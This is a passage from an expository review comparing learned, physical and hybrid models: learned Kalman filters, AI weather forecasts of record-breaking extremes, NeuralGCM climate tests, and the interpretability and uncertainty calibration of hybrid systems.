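A fixed step reduces accuracy when it is wrong and there are enough data to learn something better, or when it leaves out useful information, as bundle adjustment does with photographs that do not overlap. A correct step reduces what the network has to learn. In the test with circular motion, assuming that the motion is linear leaves only four numbers to estimate from the training runs. Oh and colleagues put these estimates into a classical filter, along with the true noise variances, and its error was within 1% of the optimum. Mamba had to learn everything, and its error was 28% above the optimum.

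If the fixed step is wrong in a known way, correcting it can work better than leaving the network to compensate. In one test, Revach and colleagues rotated the sensor by 10 degrees. KalmanNet came close to the optimum by adjusting its gain, and reached it when they first estimated the sensor's true orientation from the data and used it in the equations.

The choice also depends on how often conditions change. In the test by Falcon and colleagues, the networks trained on constant noise had about a third less error than the badly set classical filter before the noise jumped, and about 15% more just after. The learned gain is probably the better choice for a vehicle whose sensors rarely change, but the badly set filter may be better if the noise jumps every few steps.

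## Weather and climate models under unprecedented conditions

In most of the comparisons of hybrids so far, researchers created the shift, for example by adding noise to a sensor or training a denoiser on the wrong kind of picture. Weather produces shifts naturally. A record temperature, for example, is by definition outside the range previously observed at that place and time of year. Physical, learned and hybrid models also forecast the same atmosphere from similar starting data, and researchers can soon measure each model's error against observations.

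A physical weather model solves the equations of fluid motion for the whole atmosphere and uses simplified formulas for processes too small to simulate, such as the formation of clouds. GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi are end-to-end networks that predict the state of the atmosphere some hours ahead from its current state, and repeat this step to forecast further ahead. All three learned from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physical model.

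### Record heat, cold and wind

In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) compared these networks with HRES, the high-resolution physical model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). They divided the world's land, except Antarctica, into 244,450 cells. For each cell and calendar month, they found the highest and lowest temperatures and the strongest wind in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017. Any more extreme value in the test years, 2018 and 2020, counted as a record, so a warm January day could be a heat record. In 2020 there were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. These came from far fewer separate events, because one heatwave can break records in many neighbouring cells.

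Across all weather in 2020, the three networks forecast wind more accurately than HRES at nearly all lead times (how far ahead a forecast is made), and GraphCast and FuXi also forecast temperature more accurately at most lead times. For record-breaking heat, cold and wind, however, HRES had smaller errors than every network at almost all lead times, and its advantage was largest in short-range forecasts. The results for 2018, which did not include FuXi, were similar.

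The networks underestimated the number and intensity of records. In two-day forecasts, the networks' errors grew almost linearly with the margin by which the weather broke the old record. HRES's error hardly grew with the margin for cold records, and it only mildly underestimated heat and wind records. Zhang and colleagues infer that the networks have an implicit ceiling near the most extreme values in their training data, which the equations of motion lack.

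### Averages or ceilings?

Training to minimise squared error may also explain why the networks forecast too few records. It teaches them to output an average of the plausible outcomes, as it does for the denoisers in image reconstruction. Suppose the record is 38 °C and next week's temperature is equally likely to be 30 °C or 40 °C. The forecast that minimises the expected squared error is 35 °C, which is below the record. HRES simulates a single possible future, so it would forecast a record about half of the time. A network can therefore forecast too few records even if it has learned the correct probabilities.

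Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, point out that even an ideal forecast of the average outcome would have errors that grow with the margin by which a day breaks the record. Suppose a day's departure from normal temperature is the sum of a predictable part with variance 9 and an unpredictable part with variance 1, both following bell curves around zero. The best forecast of the average is the predictable part. On days that turn out to be y degrees above normal, the predictable part averages 9/(9 + 1) = 90% of y. The forecast is therefore too low by an average of 10% of y, which is 0.8 degrees when y is 8 and 1.2 when y is 12.

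It is less clear that this explains HRES's advantage. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) argues that looking only at days with observed records favours a single simulated future over an average. But in the example above, a simulation with its own unpredictable part would be too low by the same 0.8 and 1.2 degrees on average, because that part is unrelated to the real one. HRES underestimated records by less than the networks did, so it must have some other advantage.

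That advantage may come partly from the reference data. Zhang and colleagues checked the networks against ERA5, but checked HRES against ECMWF's own analysis, the estimate of current conditions from which HRES starts. When Van Velthoven and colleagues re-examined the 2020 forecasts and changed only the reference data, the ranking for heat and cold reversed, though the networks still did worse on wind. However, Zhang and colleagues also checked HRES and the operational versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather against the same ECMWF analysis, and HRES still did better on records.

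Biegert, Allen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, instead measured how much information each forecast contains. They converted each forecast into a range of probabilities, based on what happened after similar forecasts, and scored those probabilities. GraphCast then beat HRES on every type of record and at every lead time tested. These scores measure potential performance, because the researchers fitted the conversion to the same 2020 data they used for scoring. GraphCast's unconverted temperature forecasts would still have underestimated the records.

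### Ensembles and local records

Newer learned models avoid the problem of averaging by producing an ensemble, a set of possible futures. Wessel and colleagues tested two from Google, WeatherGen and WeatherNext 2, on heat records in 2022. They compared them with ECMWF's physical ensemble, both in its original form and with a simple statistical correction fitted to forecasts from 2018 and 2019. The Brier score in the table is the average squared difference between the forecast probability of a record and the outcome (1 or 0):

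| Ensemble | Records hotter than every forecast in the ensemble | Improvement in Brier score, three days ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | 39–45% | – |
| Physical, corrected | 9–16% | 14% |
| WeatherGen | 11–21% | 21% |
| WeatherNext 2 | 9–17% | 24% |

The corrected ensemble missed few records partly because it forecast too many.

The results here also depended on the reference data. ERA5 contained 622,799 heat records in 2022 and ECMWF's analysis, which the table uses, contained 795,818, but only 317,268 were in both. When scored against ERA5, the two learned ensembles lost most of their advantage, and the physical ensemble had the better Brier score for records three days ahead. When scored against measurements from 5,778 weather stations, the learned ensembles were again better, by 7% and 10% at the same lead time.

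Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four learned ensembles on weather that broke the old records by increasingly large margins. The learned ensembles beat the physical ensemble on heat and cold at almost every lead time and margin, and their advantage on heat grew with the margin. Their advantage on wind shrank as margins and lead times increased. These results are strong evidence against a general ceiling on learned temperature forecasts, but weaker evidence against one on wind forecasts.

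Weather that breaks a local record may also resemble events from other places in a network's training data. Messori, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather*, describe the rainfall in Dubai in 2024, which was about twice the highest value for the region in the training data. GraphCast and another learned model forecast it up to eight days ahead, probably because similar storms had occurred elsewhere. By contrast, the network FourCastNet predicted the strongest tropical cyclones poorly after researchers removed all strong cyclones from its training data. As with the image networks trained without drawings, performance depends on whether the training set contains anything similar.

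Messori and colleagues reviewed 73 peer-reviewed studies and concluded that physical models still predict record-breaking events better than neural networks do. They call the evidence narrow, and almost all of it concerns networks that produce a single averaged forecast.

### NeuralGCM

*Neural General Circulation Models for Weather and Climate* (Kochkov, Yuval and colleagues, 2023) describes NeuralGCM, a hybrid that keeps the equations for large-scale air motion and replaces the simplified formulas for smaller processes with a network. A fixed solver calculates how wind, temperature, pressure and moisture change as air moves around the globe. The same network processes each vertical column of air on Earth separately, along with the sunlight reaching it and the temperature of any sea below. It outputs the additional changes due to clouds, radiation, rain and small-scale motion. The solver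 adds these to the changes it calculated and moves the simulation forward.

Researchers building earlier hybrids of this kind trained the network separately and then inserted it into a physical model, which often made the simulation unstable or caused it to drift. Kochkov and colleagues trained NeuralGCM's network inside the solver, on forecasts that they gradually lengthened from six hours to as much as five days, so it could learn how its errors affect later steps. On forecasts of 2020 weather, NeuralGCM was about as accurate as GraphCast for the first one to three days. An ensemble version beat ECMWF's physical ensemble on most measures.

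NeuralGCM's fixed equations may also help it stay accurate for longer after its training period. Kochkov and colleagues trained NeuralGCM and GraphCast on data up to 2017 and tested them on each year from 2018 to 2022. GraphCast's errors were a few per cent larger by 2022, while NeuralGCM's showed no clear trend.

But the equations do not guarantee a stable simulation. Of 37 simulations meant to cover 40 years, 15 became unstable before the end.

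### Warmer seas

To imitate a warmer climate, Kochkov and colleagues raised sea surface temperatures everywhere by 1, 2 or 4 degrees and simulated 34 years with NeuralGCM. They compared one simulation at each level with CESM, a physical climate model. With 1 or 2 degrees of warming, NeuralGCM reproduced several expected changes, including extra warming high above the tropics and near the poles. With 4 degrees, the pattern was very different and probably unrealistic. The simulations also drifted, and the one with 1 degree of warming was off by about 0.25 degrees after 34 years, a quarter of the imposed warming.

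The network does better at 1 and 2 degrees of warming, possibly because a column of air over a slightly warmer sea resembles columns from warmer places in the training data. At 4 degrees, the hottest tropical columns have no close match in that data.

Chen, Leung and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Testing of a Hybrid Machine Learning-Physics Global Atmosphere Model*, repeated the test with a later version of NeuralGCM, which includes random variation and also learned from satellite measurements of rain. They ran three 36-year simulations at each of two levels of warming, and 20 one-year simulations at each of four levels. The table shows the average global response per degree of sea warming:

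| Model | Sea warming | Warming of air near the surface, per degree | Increase in rain and snow, per degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven physical models | 4 degrees | 1.05 degrees | 3.4% |
| NeuralGCM, 36 years | 2 degrees | 0.97 degrees | 4.2% |
| NeuralGCM, 36 years | 4 degrees | 0.75 degrees | 4.1% |
| NeuralGCM, one year | 2 degrees | 0.94 degrees | 3.8% |
| NeuralGCM, one year | 4 degrees | 0.89 degrees | 3.7% |

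Chen and colleagues describe the global averages as broadly consistent with those of physical models, which is fair for 2 degrees of warming but overstates the agreement for 4. In the long simulations with 4 degrees of warming, the air near the surface warmed by about 3.0 degrees, compared with 4.2 in the physical models. Chen and colleagues expected some shortfall because NeuralGCM does not simulate how the land responds to warming.

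NeuralGCM's errors were larger higher in the atmosphere. Its pattern of warming by latitude and height correlated at 0.62 with the physical models' pattern in the lower atmosphere, but at only 0.39 when the comparison included the lower stratosphere, where NeuralGCM cooled too much above the tropics. Its southern jet stream moved towards the equator, while in the physical models it moved towards the pole.

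NeuralGCM's stratospheric cooling may result from a learned shortcut. In recent decades, the lower atmosphere has warmed while the stratosphere has cooled, mainly because of changes in carbon dioxide and ozone. NeuralGCM receives neither as an input, so Chen and colleagues suspect that it learned to associate warming below with cooling above. That association does not hold in a test that warms only the sea.

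The two studies therefore disagree less than their summaries suggest. Kochkov and colleagues judged the simulation with 4 degrees of warming by its pattern, and Chen and colleagues also found serious errors in the pattern. A global average can look right when regional errors cancel. It is harder to tell whether the newer version is better, because the studies used different physical models for comparison and the first study ran only one simulation at each level of warming. Chen and colleagues also averaged their maps over 2 and 4 degrees of warming, so the maps don't show at which level the errors become serious.

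The physical models are also an imperfect standard for judging NeuralGCM. Kochkov and colleagues note that they tend to overestimate past warming high above the tropics, where NeuralGCM came closer to the observed trend. Some of the differences between NeuralGCM and the physical models in a warmer climate could therefore be improvements, but there is no direct way to check.

### Hybrids on record-breaking weather

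Zhang and colleagues mention hybrids only as a possible remedy and did not test one. The closest test is in an appendix by Wessel and colleagues, who scored NeuralGCM's ensemble on heat extremes in 2020. It beat the physical ensemble at most levels of extreme heat, but the difference was not statistically significant for records, which were not the same records that Zhang and colleagues used. NeuralGCM doesn't forecast temperature near the ground, so the test used temperature at a pressure of 850 hPa, roughly 1.5 kilometres up, on a much coarser grid. The forecasts were scored against ERA5, which favours NeuralGCM because it was trained on ERA5.

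*Constructing Extreme Heatwave Storylines with Differentiable Climate Models* (2025) reports NeuralGCM forecasts of the 2021 heatwave in the Pacific Northwest. Forecasts made two to six days ahead captured the rise and fall in temperature, but most underestimated the peak by a few degrees. NeuralGCM uses fixed equations for air motion, so these equations do not by themselves prevent a model from underestimating a record temperature.

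Other kinds of hybrid have done well on extreme weather, though mostly not on record-breaking events. Messori and colleagues report consistent gains from using a network to correct a physical model's output. In some systems, a network forecasts the large-scale weather and a physical model fills in the local detail, the reverse of NeuralGCM. During floods in northern China in 2023, one such system extended useful forecasts of extreme rainfall from 3 days ahead to 8.5 days. Messori and colleagues found little research on how physical models with a built-in network perform on extremes.

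There is therefore no direct comparison of learned, physical and hybrid models on the same record-breaking events. Much of the data needed for one is already in WeatherBench 2, a public archive that contains 2020 forecasts from HRES, NeuralGCM and all three networks. Researchers could score all of these forecasts on record-breaking temperatures at 850 hPa.

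## Whether hybrids are easier to explain

When NeuralGCM underestimates a heatwave, a researcher can at least separate the changes its fluid equations produced from those its network added, which isn't possible with GraphCast. Designers often call hybrids easier to explain for reasons like this, but they may mean different things: that the intermediate quantities have a known meaning, that engineers can trace a failure to one component, or that the system outputs an estimate of its uncertainty. A system can have one of these properties without the others. KalmanNet's gain has a clear meaning, but the original design doesn't output an uncertainty estimate. An image classifier gives a confidence score with every answer, even though its intermediate quantities have no agreed meaning.

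### What a learned gain reveals

If KalmanNet outputs a gain of 0.8, anyone who knows the Kalman filter can tell that the new estimate lies 80% of the way from the prediction to the reading. But the gain doesn't show why the network produced 0.8, because that number comes from tens of thousands of parameters, which are as opaque as those of any other network. Similarly, a doctor can look at the denoised image at each iteration of a plug-and-play method without learning why the denoiser removed a blob.

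The names given to parts of a network can also be misleading. One KalmanNet design has memory blocks meant to represent covariance matrices, but Mehrfard and colleagues report that an earlier evaluation found the blocks' contents unusable as covariances.

Still, simple measurements can expose a fault in a hybrid. Ko and Shafieezadeh (2026), in *Unscented KalmanNet*, simulated a radar tracking a turning target, with about one reading in ten badly wrong. On good readings, KalmanNet's typical position error was 53 metres, against 90 for a classical filter. On bad readings, KalmanNet's error was 355 metres and the classical filter's was 115. To find out why, they compared each estimate with the distance the radar had just reported. The average difference was 4 metres for KalmanNet and 26 for the classical filter, so KalmanNet was almost copying the radar. But this check needs only the readings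 and the final estimates, so it would work equally well on an end-to-end tracker.

### Do unrolled layers still act like iterations?

According to the survey *Interpretability of Machine Learning* (2023), the layers of an unrolled network "naturally inherit interpretability" from the algorithm. The layers are arranged like the algorithm's steps, but ordinary training optimizes only the final output, so the intermediate layers may not compute what those steps would.

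In the earlier example, the scanner measures the sum of two pixels as 10. Suppose a two-layer network without the denoiser has learned step sizes of 2 and 0.5. From a first guess of (2, 4), the first layer adds 2 × 4 = 8 to each pixel and gives (10, 12). The sum is now 22, so the error has grown from 4 to 12. The second layer subtracts 0.5 × 12 = 6 from each pixel and gives (4, 6), which fits the measurement exactly. The network would score perfectly on a training objective that measures only this fit, but it would be wrong to interpret the first layer's output as an improved estimate.

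*Robust Stochastically-Descending Unrolled Networks* (2023) therefore adds constraints to training. In one version, each layer must, on average, bring the slope of the objective closer to zero by a set fraction. *Unrolled Neural Networks for Constrained Optimization* (2026) points out that each constraint holds only with a certain probability. If that probability is 95% and failures are independent, all layers of a 20-layer network make progress in only 36% of cases. The paper proves that the effects of these failures do not accumulate, so the overall trend is more reliable than any single layer. However, the network learns to meet the constraints on training examples, and it may violate them after a domain shift.

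A classical reconstruction has a simple explanation, which is that the algorithm looked for an image that fits the measurements well and has a low penalty. *Equilibrated Zeroth-Order Unrolled Deep Networks for Accelerated MRI* (2021) notes that a learned layer need not correspond to any penalty, so a hybrid's output may not have this explanation. For example, a layer might move the left pixel's value halfway towards the right pixel's value and leave the right pixel unchanged. No penalty does this, because a penalty on the difference between two pixels would change both.

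In *Deep unfolding as iterative regularization for imaging inverse problems*, Cui, Zhu and colleagues (2022) learn a convex penalty and unroll the algorithm that minimises it into a network. They prove that the network converges to the true image if no other realistic image fits the measurements. However, the penalty is a neural network, so it is still hard to tell which images it penalises.

Some newer designs move further from the original algorithm. *Deep Unrolled Networks in Representation Space Applied to MRI Reconstruction* (Ilıcak, Imre and colleagues, 2026) describes unrolled networks as interpretable, but each iteration of its own network updates learned features instead of an image a doctor could look at.

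Monga and colleagues point out that one can also interpret a conventional network as an iterative algorithm that nobody has yet identified. If so, having the form of an algorithm does little to distinguish hybrids from end-to-end networks.

### A network that starts as an explicit algorithm

*Specific Algorithmic Interpretability of Neural Networks* (Zhang, von Seeger and colleagues, 2026) calls an interpretation generic if it applies to every possible setting of a network's parameters, and specific if it describes what one trained network computes. Unrolled networks usually have only a generic interpretation, because training can move the parameters far from any recognisable algorithm.

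To keep the specific kind, Zhang and colleagues built a texture classifier that begins as a scattering transform. This classical algorithm applies wavelet filters, each of which responds to ripples of one size and direction, takes the strength of the responses, and averages them over the image. Training then adjusts the filters, with a penalty of λ times the squared distance from their starting values. The table gives test accuracy with all the training data:

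| Dataset | Fixed transform | λ = 0 | λ = 0.1 | λ = 1 | Same network, random start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DTD | 35.4% | 43.3% | 42.3% | 40.8% | 34.1% |
| EuroSAT | 87.1% | 94.5% | 93.2% | 92.0% | 92.0% |
| MinC-2500 | 40.6% | 57.2% | 53.3% | 50.0% | 55.4% |
| SuroTex | 94.6% | 98.9% | 98.0% | 97.6% | 98.8% |

The strictest limit lowered scores by 1 to 7 points compared with unrestricted training from the same start. The drop was largest on MinC-2500, whose images are the least like pure textures. When data was scarce, the known starting point raised scores by far more than this. With 0.5% of EuroSAT's training images, the strictest version scored 62.8% and the randomly started network 45.4%.

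After training under the strictest limit, the filters had almost the same directions, frequencies and widths as before training. The filters of the randomly started network didn't even have values that average to zero, which is a basic requirement for wavelets. A person can therefore say roughly what each filter in the restricted network measures, though not necessarily why many measurements together lead to a particular label. The study tested a classifier, so it doesn't show how much accuracy an unrolled reconstruction network would lose under a similar limit.

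### Tracing a failure to one component

Gueyffier ran the flow solver with only the neighbours' weights active, and then with only the scaling of the slopes active. The weights accounted for nearly all of the gain on new obstacles and nearly all of the harm at Mach 4. An engineer therefore knows which output to retrain, or to switch off at high speeds.

The test is clean because each output has a neutral setting, in which a classical formula takes over, and because the safety limits hold for any combination of outputs. An image classifier has no comparable neutral setting. Researchers can set one of its internal values to zero, but this may put the rest of the network in a state that never occurred in training.

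Even in the flow solver, the effects of the weights and the scaling were not always separable. On the flow from the training set, the weights alone raised the error by 13.4% and the scaling alone by 7.8%, but together they raised it by only 9.0%. When the switching test identifies the responsible output, it cannot show why the learned weights suit some flows and not others.

An error is harder to trace when a learned component elsewhere in the algorithm has adapted to it. If KalmanNet has learned to compensate for a misaligned sensor, an engineer who corrects the equation for the misalignment without retraining the network may make the estimates worse.

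### Uncertainty estimates from learned filters

A classical Kalman filter calculates the variance of its error and uses it to calculate the gain. KalmanNet skips the variance calculation, so it outputs a position without a margin of error.

An engineer can sometimes recover the error variance from the gain. In one dimension, the optimal gain K = P/(P + R) implies an error variance of (1 − K)P = KR, so a gain of 0.8 and a noise variance of 1 give 0.8. *Uncertainty in Data-Driven Kalman Filtering for Partially Known State-Space Models* (2021) proves a general version, but it requires at least as many measurements as tracked quantities, which excludes a filter that tracks position and speed from position readings alone. The engineer must also know R, as *Bayesian KalmanNet* (2023) points out, and KalmanNet was designed to work without it. The formula also assumes that the gain is optimal. If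 the noise variance rises to 16 and the network still outputs a gain of 0.8, the true error variance is 10.4, as in the earlier example, but the formula gives 0.8 with the old R and 12.8 with the new one.

Mortada, Falcon and colleagues (2025) built Recursive KalmanNet around a formula that holds for any gain. For an object that stays still apart from random disturbances, the new error variance is

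(1 − K)²(P + Q) + K²R

where P is here the variance left over from the previous step. The filter calculates the part with P, and a second network supplies the part with the unknown Q and R. Training minimises

squared error / stated variance + ln(stated variance)

For a squared error of 4, this comes to 4 if the stated variance is 1, 2.4 if it is 4, and 3.0 if it is 16, so the correct variance, 4, gives the lowest value.

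In simulations with the same kind of noise in training and testing, Recursive KalmanNet's ratio of actual to stated squared error was between 0.95 and 1.1, where 1 is ideal. For Cholesky KalmanNet, another variant, it was between 1.6 and 13.5. Recursive KalmanNet's stated error no longer matched its actual error after the unfamiliar jump in sensor noise described earlier. Falcon and colleagues found that the networks had learned only variances similar to those in training. One network understated its error even before the jump, when its estimates were as accurate as the optimal filter's, so accurate estimates don't show that the stated uncertainty is right.

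Bayesian KalmanNet runs 20 versions of the gain network, each with different randomly chosen units switched off, and uses the spread of their estimates as its uncertainty. This requires no knowledge of the noise but takes about 20 times the computation. The spread can be too small because every version receives the same noisy reading. With a prediction of 10 and a reading of 13, gains of 0.7 and 0.9 give estimates of 12.1 and 12.7. If half the versions produce each estimate, the variance is only 0.09, although the true error variance may be 0.8. The training objective therefore also rewards a spread that matches the actual errors.

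Ko and Shafieezadeh's filter keeps the classical variance calculation, and its networks only adjust the noise variances and the gain, within limits. They tested it on 11 recorded indoor drone flights, each time training on ten and testing on the remaining one. The filter computed regions that should have contained the drone's true position and velocity 95% of the time, and they did so 91.2% of the time. The equivalent figure was 53.9% for Bayesian KalmanNet and 2.8% for a classical filter with fixed noise variances. The 2.8% figure mainly shows how badly those fixed values suited the flights. All the flights came from one collection, so the test involved little domain shift.

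On real traffic, some filters overstated their uncertainty and others understated it. Mehrfard and colleagues counted how often the position error was consistent with the stated uncertainty, using a test that a well-calibrated filter passes 90% of the time. Their learned filters passed 56% to 77% of the time, and two classical filters, which they had not tuned intensively, passed 33% to 45% of the time. The learned filters' typical errors were much smaller than their stated uncertainty implied, so many of their failures were probably due to overstated uncertainty. The classical filters often greatly understated theirs. In an earlier test on automotive radar, *Performance Evaluation of Deep Learning-Based State Estimation* (2024) found that KalmanNet's consistency fluctuated strongly and that most of its innovations were much larger than its stated uncertainty allowed.

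An end-to-end tracker can also output an uncertainty. *Bayesian KalmanNet* reports that such networks often track inaccurately and output uncertainties that don't match their actual errors, even when training rewards correct uncertainty. This favours keeping the filter's structure, though the comparison comes from a paper that proposes a competing hybrid.

### Explanations added after training

An end-to-end classifier has no gain to inspect, so researchers apply explanation methods to the trained network. A saliency map, for example, highlights the pixels that most affect the score for the chosen class. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues replaced networks' trained parameters with random ones and found that some methods still produced very similar maps. Such maps cannot explain what the network learned. A more direct method is to change the image and observe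 the result, as DeGrave and colleagues did when they swapped the markers on two chest X-rays. However, this method tests only the changes that somebody thinks of.

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued against relying on explanations of opaque models in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2018). No such explanation can be completely faithful, because it would then be equivalent to the model. One that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and the user can't tell when. Rudin also disputed that interpretable models must be less accurate. In one example, a few rules about age, sex and past offences predicted re-arrest about as well as COMPAS, a proprietary system used in US courts.

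Rudin's argument only partly supports hybrids. Rudin says that physical constraints can make a model interpretable, and KalmanNet's prediction and correction steps fit that description. But the network that computes the gain is an opaque model of the kind Rudin objects to. A classical filter with trained noise variances fits the argument better, because it has few learned numbers and each has a physical meaning.

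One reply is that Rudin's most convincing examples use tables of meaningful facts, such as a person's age, rather than the pixels of a photograph. Rudin and co-authors have built image classifiers that explain an answer by showing similar parts of training images, but a network still determines which parts count as similar. The philosopher Alex John London replied in 2019 that careful testing matters more than explanation, noting that doctors prescribed aspirin for decades without knowing how it worked. This reply is weaker under domain shift, because test results are evidence only about conditions like those tested.

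Few studies have measured whether explanations help people catch errors. In *"Why Should I Trust You?"* (2016), Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin showed 27 machine learning students a classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Ten trusted it before seeing explanations of its answers, and three did afterwards. However, the researchers had deliberately trained the classifier to make this mistake, and a single striking cue is easy to see.

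*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh et al., 2021) is less encouraging. People who saw the inner workings of a simple model of apartment prices were better at predicting its outputs but worse at noticing its large mistakes, apparently because the detail distracted them. A visible gain might distract an engineer in the same way.

There seem to be no such experiments on hybrids. The researchers who diagnosed the flow solver and the radar tracker had reference answers, so they already knew that the results were wrong. An engineer usually has no reference answers when a filter runs in unfamiliar conditions on the road.
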